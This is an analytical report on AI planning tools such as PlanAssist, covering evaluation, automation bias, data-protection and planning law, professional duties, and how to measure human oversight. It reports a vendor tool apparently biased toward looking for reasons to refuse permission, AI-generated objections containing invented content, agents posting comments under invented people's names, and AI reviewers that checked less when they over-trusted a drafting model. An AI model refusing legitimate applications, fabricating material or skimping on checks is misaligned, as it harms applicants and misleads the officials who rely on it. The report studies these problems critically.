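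The marking scheme also set no pass mark for correct decisions or false approvals. A company could earn full marks on these measures with any error rate, as long as it calculated the rate accurately, explained the errors and presented a good plan to reduce them. That's reasonable for a prototype built in two weeks, but a tool for every council needs a maximum rate of false approvals, which should be set before anyone sees the results.

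Camden's 100 or so cases could support a better test, but only if the team didn't use them to improve the software. If the team adjusted the software until it did well on those cases, its results on them wouldn't show how well it would do on new ones. The mix of approvals and refusals also matters, because software that always recommends approval will usually agree with a council that refuses few applications.

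Agreement with past decisions isn't quite the same as accuracy either, because officers make mistakes. The tender allowed for this by asking companies to point out anything the original officer had missed. If PlanAssist flags a protected tree that the officer overlooked, a simple agreement rate would count that as an error. An independent planner would have to review the disagreements to determine whether the officer or the software was right.

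### The officer's role and near-instant decisions

MHCLG describes PlanAssist as a tool for administrative work. It sorts applications, finds relevant policies and flags constraints, while the officer balances competing considerations and judges the effect on people's homes. The ministry says this division of work "will not change". Ministers promise in the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision.

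DSIT's award notice describes a broader job, which includes helping with administrative processes, such as policy research, and analytical ones, including "planning balance evaluation" and decision reasoning. Software has to do some of this analysis to recommend accepting or declining an application. Suppose the Barnet extension projects half a metre further than the council's guideline allows but does little harm to the neighbours. A recommendation to accept it includes a judgment about how much the guideline matters. The officer can reconsider that judgment, but she starts from the software's answer. In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators agreed with an AI much more often when they could see its recommendation.

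In this report's terms, the recommendation is formally advisory, because the officer can overrule it and the builders mention no special procedure for doing so. In practice, it may work more like a default score, because agreeing with it takes less work. Most of her report is already written, and if she disagrees she has to rewrite the reasoning and perhaps the conditions, possibly with thirty other applications waiting.

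The display could add to this pressure. GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) includes a video frame of an application form with a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". If the real screen looks like that, the officer sees the recommendation before she has studied the case. The tender called for output that a person could scan quickly and trust, but trust helps only when the recommendation is right. It also called for more useful features, such as clear warnings about uncertainty, missing information and conflicts between policies.

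The government's long-term aim puts more strain on the officer's role. DSIT's notice describes a vision of "near-instant decisions for straightforward applications", while MHCLG writes of "near instant processing for routine decisions". This is compatible with human review if the software drafts almost instantly and an officer then spends half an hour on the draft, but not if the whole decision is to be near-instant. An officer reading 250 words a minute needs six minutes to read a 1,500-word report, without looking at any drawings. With 40 drafts a day, she would have about ten minutes for each, which is enough to approve them but hardly enough to review every line and check it against the plans.

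Her check may also be the last. In June, the government laid regulations for a national scheme of delegation to speed up decisions on small applications by having officers make them instead of committees of councillors.

England already lets people build many small extensions without a planning application if they follow published rules on matters such as height and depth. If ministers want some extensions to get an immediate answer, Parliament could widen those rules. This would be more open, because everyone would know that the decision followed from a rule. An officer who approves a draft in 30 seconds gives the family an answer just as quickly, but her name on the report suggests a judgment that she had no time to make. The law on automated decisions and officers' reports, covered in the next section, also affects how little review she can give a draft.

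### Why supporters want it

Supporters argue that the present system fails applicants. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, says that 80% of practices in its research had significant delays because of planning backlogs, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects. He welcomes the experiment as long as architects and planners keep critical oversight. In *London's Delay Tax*, written for Britain Remade, which campaigns for more building, Dumitriu and McCarron studied 10,606 London applications for developments of 25 homes or fewer and found that councils decided 55% of them late, by an average of 20 weeks.

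These figures don't show how long families wait for an extension. PlanAssist could help with larger schemes mainly by freeing officers' time, and even a modest saving might do that. Suppose 100 householder applications arrive each week, each takes five hours, and a team has 475 hours to spend on them. It needs 500, so its backlog grows by five applications a week. If the tool really saves 35% of the work, the team can finish all 100 in 325 hours, leaving 150 hours for the backlog and complex schemes.

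The gain depends on how much of officers' time goes on householder cases. MHCLG says that householder and similar applications make up around 70% of an officer's workload, but in the government's press release, nearly 70% is their share of applications. The 69% in DSIT's notice covers a wider category that includes other small applications. A loft conversion takes much less work than a housing estate, so householder cases probably take up less than 70% of officers' hours.

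Councils could also employ fewer officers as PlanAssist does more of the work, which would leave no one with extra time for complex cases. Benali Hamdache, a London Assembly member and Islington councillor, asked his council's planning department how it hoped to spend the extra income from higher planning fees. He said the answer was "technology rather than people".

MHCLG also reports that planners who tested the prototype think it can make their jobs more satisfying, with less paperwork and more time for site visits and conversations. That's plausible, though these planners came from councils that had volunteered.

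Consistency is another argument in the tool's favour. Two families applying to build the same extension on the same street should get the same decision, but at present the decision may depend on which officer handles the application. Software could reduce this variation. It could also repeat the same mistake in 317 councils, whereas human officers would make different ones. A shared mistake is easier to correct, but only if someone looks for it and finds it.

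### What witnesses told the London Assembly

The planning committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, is investigating these questions in *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026). At a hearing in October, Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, described a biased tool he had seen. An unnamed Californian company bidding for the government contract had asked for his advice, and its software had processed three or four applications. Kiely said that when he was a team leader he could tell which officer had written a report, and that this software also had a "personality", which was to look for a problem so that it could refuse permission. When he raised this, the company replied, "Oh, it will learn."

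Kiely did not suggest that the software was PlanAssist, and three or four applications are too few to establish a refusal rate for any tool. But the fault he describes is serious. Planning policies often conflict, and a good extension may breach one of them slightly. Software that stops at the first breach skips the weighing that officers are supposed to do. The tender may even have encouraged caution, because it counted only false approvals as critical errors. A tool that refused everything would make no critical errors, although it would do badly on correct decisions. Councils should therefore track wrong refusals as well.

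Kiely isn't opposed to AI in planning. In June, he praised Extract, another government tool, which turns old planning documents into usable data. At the hearing, he warned that AI systems could "overpromise and underdeliver".

#### AI-written objections

Several witnesses were more worried about what people submit. Nissa Shahid, who leads digital planning at the engineering firm Arup, said that opponents of a scheme used to share a template letter and now use AI to write their objections. People can buy such an objection for £99. She said many look impressive but have little substance, and that planning lawyers describe submissions in which half the content is invented. Kiely asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to object to a house at the end of a neighbour's garden. Both wrote four or five pages that sounded good but were, in his words, "complete rubbish".

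PlanAssist's summaries could save officers hours of reading when an application draws many letters. Kiely expects councils to put long objections into an AI system that turns them into ten bullet points. But a summary might leave out one resident's short note about a kitchen window when 200 polished letters discuss "character". An invented precedent could also look more credible in a neat summary than in the original letter. The officer should be able to open the letters behind each point and should check any case or policy they cite.

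Andrew Boff, an independent Assembly member, said that councils have always had to deal with petitions, and asked whether this was like complaining about the weather. Kiely replied that it all costs money. Boff still has a point, and AI can also help someone with a valid objection who struggles to write formal English or can't afford a consultant.

#### Unequal influence and simulated committees

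Lauren Andres, a planning professor at University College London, warned that AI could favour people with better technology and skills, who can "influence the algorithm". A developer's consultant could keep running a proposal through a similar model, changing the wording until the model recommends approval. The neighbours will usually see only the final version. This is the kind of gaming described in the previous section, and it would work best on written statements, where an applicant can improve the argument without changing the building.

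Developers can already enter a scheme into a simulation of a planning committee and see a predicted vote. Chris de Gruben, head of property at the consultancy Artefact, said his firm had built virtual committees for every local authority, in which one simulated councillor might care about cycling and another about green spaces. Osley's report gives no evidence of how well these simulations predict real votes. If they work, a developer might add the cycle parking that a councillor has wanted for years, or just enough greenery in the drawings to win her vote.

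These simulations matter more for large schemes than for the Barnet extension, which would probably never reach a committee. De Gruben's other warning applies to both. He said he could build agents that invent people and send in comments under their names, and that this will "100 per cent happen". Councils already have reason to judge objections by their content rather than their number, but these comments can also contain made-up facts about noise or parking.

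On 25 November, the London Assembly announced in *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) that the committee would continue its investigation. At its next session, planned for late November, the committee was to question City Hall's chief digital officer and planners from Barnet, Lambeth, Ealing and Greenwich. Barnet's planners may have the most to add. Their council has tested PlanAssist since May, so they should know whether its officers have used the tool on live applications and how often those officers have changed its recommendations.

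## Assigning responsibility: law and professional rules

Suppose the planning software in Barnet misses the protected oak, the officer approves the draft report, and the builders cut through the tree's roots. The family's architect had left the tree off the drawings, and the vendor's software didn't find it on the council's map. The officer signed the report, but the council had given her forty drafts to check that day. The architect, the vendor, the officer and the council could each have prevented the damage, and each can blame one of the others.

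The law doesn't usually pick just one of them. It gives each party its own duties:

| Who | Answers to | For |
|---|---|---|
| Designer who signs | The client, and a professional body or licensing board | Using reasonable skill and care, including when relying on a score |
| Firm | The client and any regulator of the firm | Choosing the software, training staff and giving them time to check |
| Public authority | The courts, the data protection regulator and voters | Making a lawful decision |
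| Vendor | The buyer, and sometimes people the product injures | Supplying what the contract promises, without dangerous defects |

On a private project such as Alkmaar, most disputes would be about contract and negligence. In England, an architect generally has to show the skill and care of a reasonably competent architect, and American courts apply a similar standard. Following a score isn't a defence in itself. An architect who missed that the daylight model left out a tower next door is probably liable if a competent architect would have noticed. She may have a good defence if most competent architects would have relied on the same simulation, even though it was wrong. Overriding a well-tested score can also count against her, for example if she trusted her eye over the simulation and the flat turned out dark.

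A firm that has compensated its client can try to recover the money from the vendor, but software licences often cap what the vendor owes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim for injury or property damage without proving that the maker was careless, though they still have to prove that a defect caused the harm. The directive doesn't cover a developer's loss when a top-ranked layout earns less than the software predicted.

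### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on whether this applies to a vendor that only supplies a number for somebody else to use in deciding.

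A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. The agency gave her the score and an outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. On the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating the score was therefore itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because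 SCHUFA could refuse on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A decision covered by Article 22 is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so calling a score advisory does not keep it outside Article 22 if people almost always follow it.

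A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people rely on the score, though. Suppose officers follow 98 of 100 recommendations. If they would have reached the same answer in 96 of those cases without seeing the recommendation, the software changed only two decisions, but if they would have done so in only 70, it changed 28. The court set no percentage, so an organisation that wants to defend its process should measure how often officers agree with the software both when they see its recommendation and when they don't.

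Article 22 also applies only to decisions about individual people, so many design scores fall outside it. The Alkmaar ranking evaluates layouts, not individuals. A score that predicts which tenants will pay their rent is clearly covered. A score for a home extension is harder to classify, because permission gives the family a legal right to build, but the software mostly assesses a building. A council would be wise to assume that the rule applies, since the file contains the family's details and the safeguards cost little compared with a lawsuit.

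Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text had dropped the rewrite. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed on their position on the package on 21 October. The current text applies until they and the European Parliament adopt a new one.

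### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. If software alone makes a significant decision about someone, the organisation must tell them, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide a person to reconsider it.

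The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, although ministers can define it for particular cases with Parliament's approval. The data protection regulator gives its view in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should:

- review the decision early enough to affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
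- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before any particular case. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

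An officer who approves a draft in 30 seconds would probably fail this test, although she has the authority to change the recommendation. The council would then be making a solely automated decision, even if an officer's name is on the report. If the decision counts as being about the family, data protection law would usually allow it, provided the council offered them the safeguards. The safeguards would help the neighbour with the dark kitchen less, because she may not be able to show that the decision was about her.

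The rule is stricter for health information. If a family explains that they need a ground-floor bathroom because a child uses a wheelchair, a solely automated decision based even partly on that fact needs explicit consent or, broadly, both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. A council that aims for near-instant answers should send such applications to an officer.

The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate planning decisions to a committee, an officer or another council, but it doesn't mention software. If an officer approves the software's result without considering it, a challenger could argue that nobody with the legal power to make the decision actually made it. That argument would be much weaker if Parliament allowed councils to delegate decisions to software.

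At the other extreme, many simple rule checks fall outside the data protection rules. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has software apply its choice. A check that every stair is at least 36 inches wide is similar because a person has already set the rule. By contrast, a model used to decide whether an extension would harm a neighbour has to make its own assessment.

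Organisations often misjudge whether their software supports decisions or makes them. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Many called their software decision support, but the evidence suggested that it was often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. A council could easily make the same mistake in planning.

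The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's work on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

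### Does the EU AI Act cover design scores?

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, a provider must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

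Those duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original 2 August deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

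The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* also mentions critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Architectural design and planning permission aren't on the list, so software that ranks housing layouts or recommends a decision on an extension is probably not high-risk unless it also does something listed. The Act also wouldn't normally govern an English council's decision about an English house.

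Software can become high-risk when its use changes. Using a model judge to compare façades for a developer is outside the listed fields, but using it to grade a university's architecture students is inside one of them. Using it to evaluate the performance of an office's architects probably is too. Whether a buyer's software is high-risk therefore depends on what decision the score will inform, which may change after the purchase.

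A European planning authority could still follow Article 14 voluntarily. The article's requirements are sensible for any score that is more than advisory, and an authority that can't meet them should question why it is giving the score that much weight.

### When a misleading report makes a permission unlawful

In England, the council has to defend a planning decision in court, whoever drafted the report. An applicant can appeal against a refusal to a planning inspector. A neighbour who objects to an approval cannot appeal and has to ask the High Court, usually within six weeks, to review the decision. The court considers only whether the decision was lawful, not whether the development should have been approved.

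The main test for officers' reports comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling BC* (2017), which concerned planning permission for four homes in Kent. Judges read a report as a whole and "with reasonable benevolence", and excuse minor mistakes. Planning permission is unlawful if the report misled councillors in a material way, nobody corrected the error before the decision, and the decision "would or might have been different" without the error. The challenger in *Mansell* lost because the court found nothing wrong with the officer's advice.

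The judgment describes three kinds of serious error, all of which software can make: getting an important fact wrong, misstating what a policy means, and leaving out something the councillors needed to know. The courts also generally assume that councillors who followed a recommendation did so for the reasons in the report, so a mistake in an AI-written draft can become part of the reasons for the decision.

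An omission alone can make an officer's report misleading. *Court flags misleading planning report*, by the law firm TLT, describes a report that was materially misleading because the officer failed to list two policies from the development plan. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers' report* covers a case in Chiswick, west London, where Hounslow council had refused a scheme for 104 flats but a planning inspector allowed it on appeal. When the developer later proposed 132 flats, the officers' report compared the new scheme with the old one and criticised the old one in ways that contradicted the inspector. The committee approved the new scheme in August 2025. The judge found that the committee had proceeded on a false premise and quashed the permission. Software that summarises policies but misses an old appeal decision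 could cause the same problem.

Scores can also be misused in reports. The High Court case *Guerry* (2018) concerned a proposed hotel on Shepherd's Bush Green in west London. The developer's consultants had calculated the loss of daylight at 36 nearby properties, using two measures. One is the amount of sky visible from the middle of a window. By the usual guideline, people will notice the loss if this figure falls below 27% and below 80% of its previous value. The other is how much of the room receives light directly from the sky.

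The officer looked at the second measure only where a property failed the first. Sabine Guerry, who owned a flat behind the site, argued that a property had to pass both, so the report had wrongly listed some homes as meeting the guidelines. She also argued that the report had repeated a false claim by the developer's agent that trees would hide the hotel. Whether or not she was right, a council should test drafting software for both problems, because the software could easily apply thresholds in the wrong order or repeat an applicant's claim as fact.

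The officer also left 55 Pennard Road off both the list of 24 properties that met the guideline and the list of 11 that didn't. Counting the 35 listed properties would have caught the mistake.

The officer's treatment of one window was more careful. The window's score would drop from 6.6% to 5.0%, a loss of 24%, so it failed the 80% test. The officer explained that the percentage loss was large mainly because the window had little light to begin with. Readers can see how the officer reached that judgment, even if they disagree with it. Any report that goes against a score should explain its reason just as clearly.

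The *Mansell* test is about misleading councillors, but officers decide most household extensions themselves. A neighbour challenging an officer's decision would argue that the officer had ignored a relevant fact or misunderstood a policy. It isn't clear whether judges would read an unchecked AI draft as generously as a report by a professional planner, so the safest course for an officer is to check the facts, policies and omissions that could change the result before turning to the wording.

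### Professional duties and professional advice

Professional bodies publish both rules and opinions about AI, and designers can get into trouble by confusing them. The most detailed rules for the property professions come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a standard that has applied to RICS members and firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. Almost all its provisions use "must", which marks a duty in RICS standards, rather than "should", which marks best practice. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same.

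The standard covers AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report. Before using such a system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the right tool, considering the alternatives and the risks of error and bias. A standing policy is enough if the firm reviews it periodically. The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems and update its list of risks at least quarterly. Before buying software, it must ask the vendor in writing about matters such as training data and liability. If the vendor won't answer, the firm must record the missing information as a risk.

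Someone then has to decide whether each output is reliable enough to use and put that decision in writing, including the assumptions, any concerns and whether anything could reduce those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor has to prepare or supervise the written decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't fit for its purpose, the firm has to tell the client in writing.

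The firm also has to tell clients, in advance and in writing, when and why it will use AI. The contract has to explain how clients can contest the use of AI, seek redress and, where possible, opt out.

For automated or high-volume output, RICS accepts that checking everything would generally be disproportionate. Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output. The standard sets no sample size, and a small sample can miss errors. If 20 of 1,000 automated assessments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a one in three chance of containing none of them.

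A firm could follow the RICS rule by checking a sample of its automated assessments, but data protection law would still apply. If the assessments in effect decide whether people get mortgages, those not sampled would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft. The firm would have to review each of these individually or provide the legal safeguards.

The distinction between duty and advice is sharper for British planners. The Royal Town Planning Institute advises government and the profession that AI should support planners' discretion, but its code of conduct binds members and requires them to exercise independent professional judgment. The code doesn't forbid a planner from agreeing with software, but one who signs a recommendation she thinks is wrong because disagreeing takes too long would have difficulty justifying that under the code.

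American licensing law puts more weight on how a design was produced. State laws generally allow architects to seal drawings only if they prepared them or had "responsible control" over their preparation, with some exceptions. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards' model law has long defined responsible control as the control and detailed knowledge an architect would ordinarily have during the work. Under that model, reviewing and correcting drawings after someone else has finished them isn't enough. Engineers have a similar concept, "responsible charge", which their model law describes as direct control and personal supervision. The model laws are only recommendations until a state adopts them, so an architect has to check the wording where she practises.

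An architect has a good case that she controlled a plan if she set the limits for the software's search, worked through the result and changed the parts that didn't work. Her case is weak if she received a finished plan with a score of 94 and sealed it, because the seal implies knowledge that she can't get from the score. A client who relies on the seal expects her to be able to explain why a beam is where it is, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the junior staff she would otherwise supervise.

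### The named person and the moral crumple zone

Rules that require a signature can put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

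One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators received much of the early blame. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed on the control panel because the indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. In both cases, people made serious mistakes that the design of the system had made more likely.

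The officer with forty drafts a day is in a similar position. She has about ten minutes for each, she didn't choose the software, and she may not know which maps it searched. If she misses the oak, the council and the vendor can easily call the damage human error because she signed.

The case for naming the officer anyway is that somebody has to be answerable. Without a name, the family may hear that the system recommended approval, the vendor may say the council made the decision, and the council may say it followed its procedure. A named officer can explain what she did. Being named also gives her a personal reason to look carefully, and her professional body can discipline her, which it can't do to a model. Her signature gives her some power too, because an employer who needs it has to listen if she refuses to sign.

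That argument is convincing only if the officer can use her power to refuse to sign. If refusing would make her miss her targets, she has very little of that power, and adding her name mostly makes the council look more careful than it is. The RICS standard partly addresses this by giving the firm its own duties, including training staff and investigating software before buying it, but it doesn't guarantee the named surveyor a minimum amount of time.

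The best answer to Elish is to make more than one person responsible. One manager should answer for testing and buying the software, another for how much authority the score has and how much work officers are given, and the officer for the individual decision. If the officer ignored a software warning about the oak, she should answer for that. If the council's map was out of date, the person who approved the data should answer for it. If she had no realistic chance of finding the tree in ten minutes, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever allowed her only that long.

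### A decision record

A short record written at the time makes it much easier to sort out these questions later. It can also help meet several requirements at once. The ICO asks for evidence of the person's role, and RICS asks for a record of the assumptions and concerns involved in relying on an output. Regulations from 2014 already require English council officers who grant permission under delegated powers to record their reasons and any alternatives they considered and rejected.

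In the example below, a planning officer overrides an advisory score, and an architect accepts a default score. The details are invented.

| | Override | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Rear extension to a house, 4 metres deep | Balcony above a ground-floor living room |
| **Software and version** | Planning assistant, version 3.2 | Daylight simulation, version 8.1 |
| **Output** | Approve, with a condition to protect the oak's roots | Fail: the room is below the client's daylight target |
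| **Authority of the score** | Advisory, set by the head of planning | Default, set by the client |
| **View before seeing the output** | Probably acceptable; need to see the neighbour's side | Bright enough; fairly sure |
| **What the person checked** | Visited the site; compared the drawings with the tree map | Window size and balcony depth in the model; whether the building opposite will stay |
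| **Concerns about the output** | The drawings omit the neighbour's kitchen window | None that would change the result |
| **Decision and reason** | Do not approve as drawn. The extension would block most of the light to the neighbour's only kitchen window. | Follow the score. No fact is missing from the model, and an impression of brightness isn't enough to set it aside. |
| **Alternative considered** | Approve at 4 metres; rejected because of the window | Keep the deep balcony; rejected because the client prefers daylight |
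| **Next step** | Ask the family for a 3-metre extension | Reduce the balcony from 2.4 to 1.8 metres and run the simulation again |
| **Who answers for the decision** | Case officer, by name | Project architect, by name |
| **Who answers for the software** | Digital planning manager, by name | Head of building physics, by name |
| **How to challenge it** | Contact the council; appeal if it refuses permission | Ask the architect for a review under the contract |
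| **When to check the result** | After any appeal | Residents' survey one year after they move in |

The software can fill in several of these rows. The person has to write the first view, the checks, the concerns and the reason, which might take five minutes. The office should save the drawings and the software's full output with the record, because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks about the decision.

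## Checking that human review works

A decision record shows what one officer checked on one extension. To find out how many bad recommendations the officer's team approved that month, the head of planning has to look for them, because nobody records a mistake they didn't notice.

Ben Green (2021) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* why nobody should take human review on trust. He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the checking required of them, and that the policies make bad tools look acceptable. A council that wouldn't let faulty software decide applications alone may adopt it if an officer signs each decision, and the council and the vendor can then blame the officer for the errors. The officer's power to override the software adds to the false reassurance, because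 people often overrule software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

### Green's remedy and the evidence since

Green wants to shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring any tool it adopted. In Barnet, before voting on PlanAssist, councillors would see how many of its wrong recommendations officers catch.

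Experiments would be slow and expensive if every council ran its own, but the government could run them once and publish the results. A vote can settle whether the errors officers miss are acceptable, which is partly a question of values, but it can't establish that officers catch errors.

Some later experiments are more encouraging than Green's survey. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial in American child protection with 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 predicting a child's risk of going into foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

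Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. This estimate rests on modelling, because the agency couldn't use the algorithm alone to decide real cases. The teams also had information the algorithm lacked and discussed each family together, advantages that a planning officer with forty drafts doesn't have. The trial is good evidence against the view that human discretion is always a sham, but it is also the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

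In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them worse.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Human review can therefore help or do nothing, so an office has to check whether its own review helps.

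### What the override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the tool in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they were obeying it blindly or it was usually right.

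The override rate does put a ceiling on what reviewers can achieve. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 3%, they catch at most 30% of its errors, and that assumes every override is correct. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 wrong:

| Reviewers' behaviour | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
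| Few overrides, all correct | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Few overrides, half correct | 30 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| More overrides, two-thirds correct | 120 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Overrides at random | 450 | 45 | 405 | 460 |

Reviewers who override 30 cases and get half of them wrong leave as many wrong decisions as the tool would have made alone. The best result comes from people who override four times as often and make 40 mistakes of their own. But a high override rate doesn't show that review works either. In the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that professionals followed the advice in only 55% of cases but didn't favour the fair advice over the biased advice.

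A low correction rate may also have nothing to do with the reviewers' judgment. Advisers in Poland's job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. For reasons like this, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

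### What else to measure

#### Overrides later judged right

An office needs someone to judge what share of its overrides were correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a reviewer biased presupposes knowing the true answer. Experts may not agree on one. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions in a hospital study. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. One senior planner's verdict on an override is therefore weak evidence. It would be better to have three planners judge each override without knowing who decided what, and the office should count split verdicts as disputed.

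Planning appeals already provide a check on officers' decisions, but only on refusals. If an officer wrongly changes a "refuse" to an "approve", the applicant won't appeal.

The office should also look at the errors reviewers missed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong recommendations from the general readiness to object:

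sensitivity = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right ones overridden)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. An officer who overrides 65% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 2.0. A colleague who overrides 80% of wrong recommendations and 40% of right ones catches more errors, but her sensitivity is only 1.1 because she rejects so many right recommendations. She probably needs better information or training, while the more sensitive officer may just need encouragement to override more readily.

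#### Time per case

Speed is ambiguous too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search in which an error is equally likely to turn up in any minute:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−minutes spent / average minutes needed)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, two minutes of checking would catch 33% of errors and ten minutes would catch 86%. An officer who has ten minutes per draft and needs six to read it has four left to compare it with the plans, enough to catch 55% of errors. These estimates are too high if the error is something she can't see from her desk, such as a kitchen window missing from the drawings.

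Lijo's model also implies that a better tool may not lead to fewer bad decisions. A reviewer who weighs her time against the harm from a missed error will check less as the tool improves, so about as many errors get through until the tool is good enough not to need checking. If she trusts the tool too much, she works faster but misses more errors. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people. When he told them that the drafting model erred one-tenth as often as it really did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. A manager who sees review times fall should therefore check the error rate too.

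#### Differences between reviewers

If an office assigns similar cases at random, its reviewers should override recommendations at similar rates. Suppose one officer overrides 6 of 200 recommendations and another overrides 24 of 200. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the numbers don't show which officer is right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of judges and algorithms, describes research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. Additional information helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but not the weaker ones', so the better judges were probably using it. The office should ask its best reviewers what information they use.

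It should also break overrides down by score, because an average over all cases would hide any difference in how reviewers treat middling and extreme scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

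#### Outcomes after building or launch

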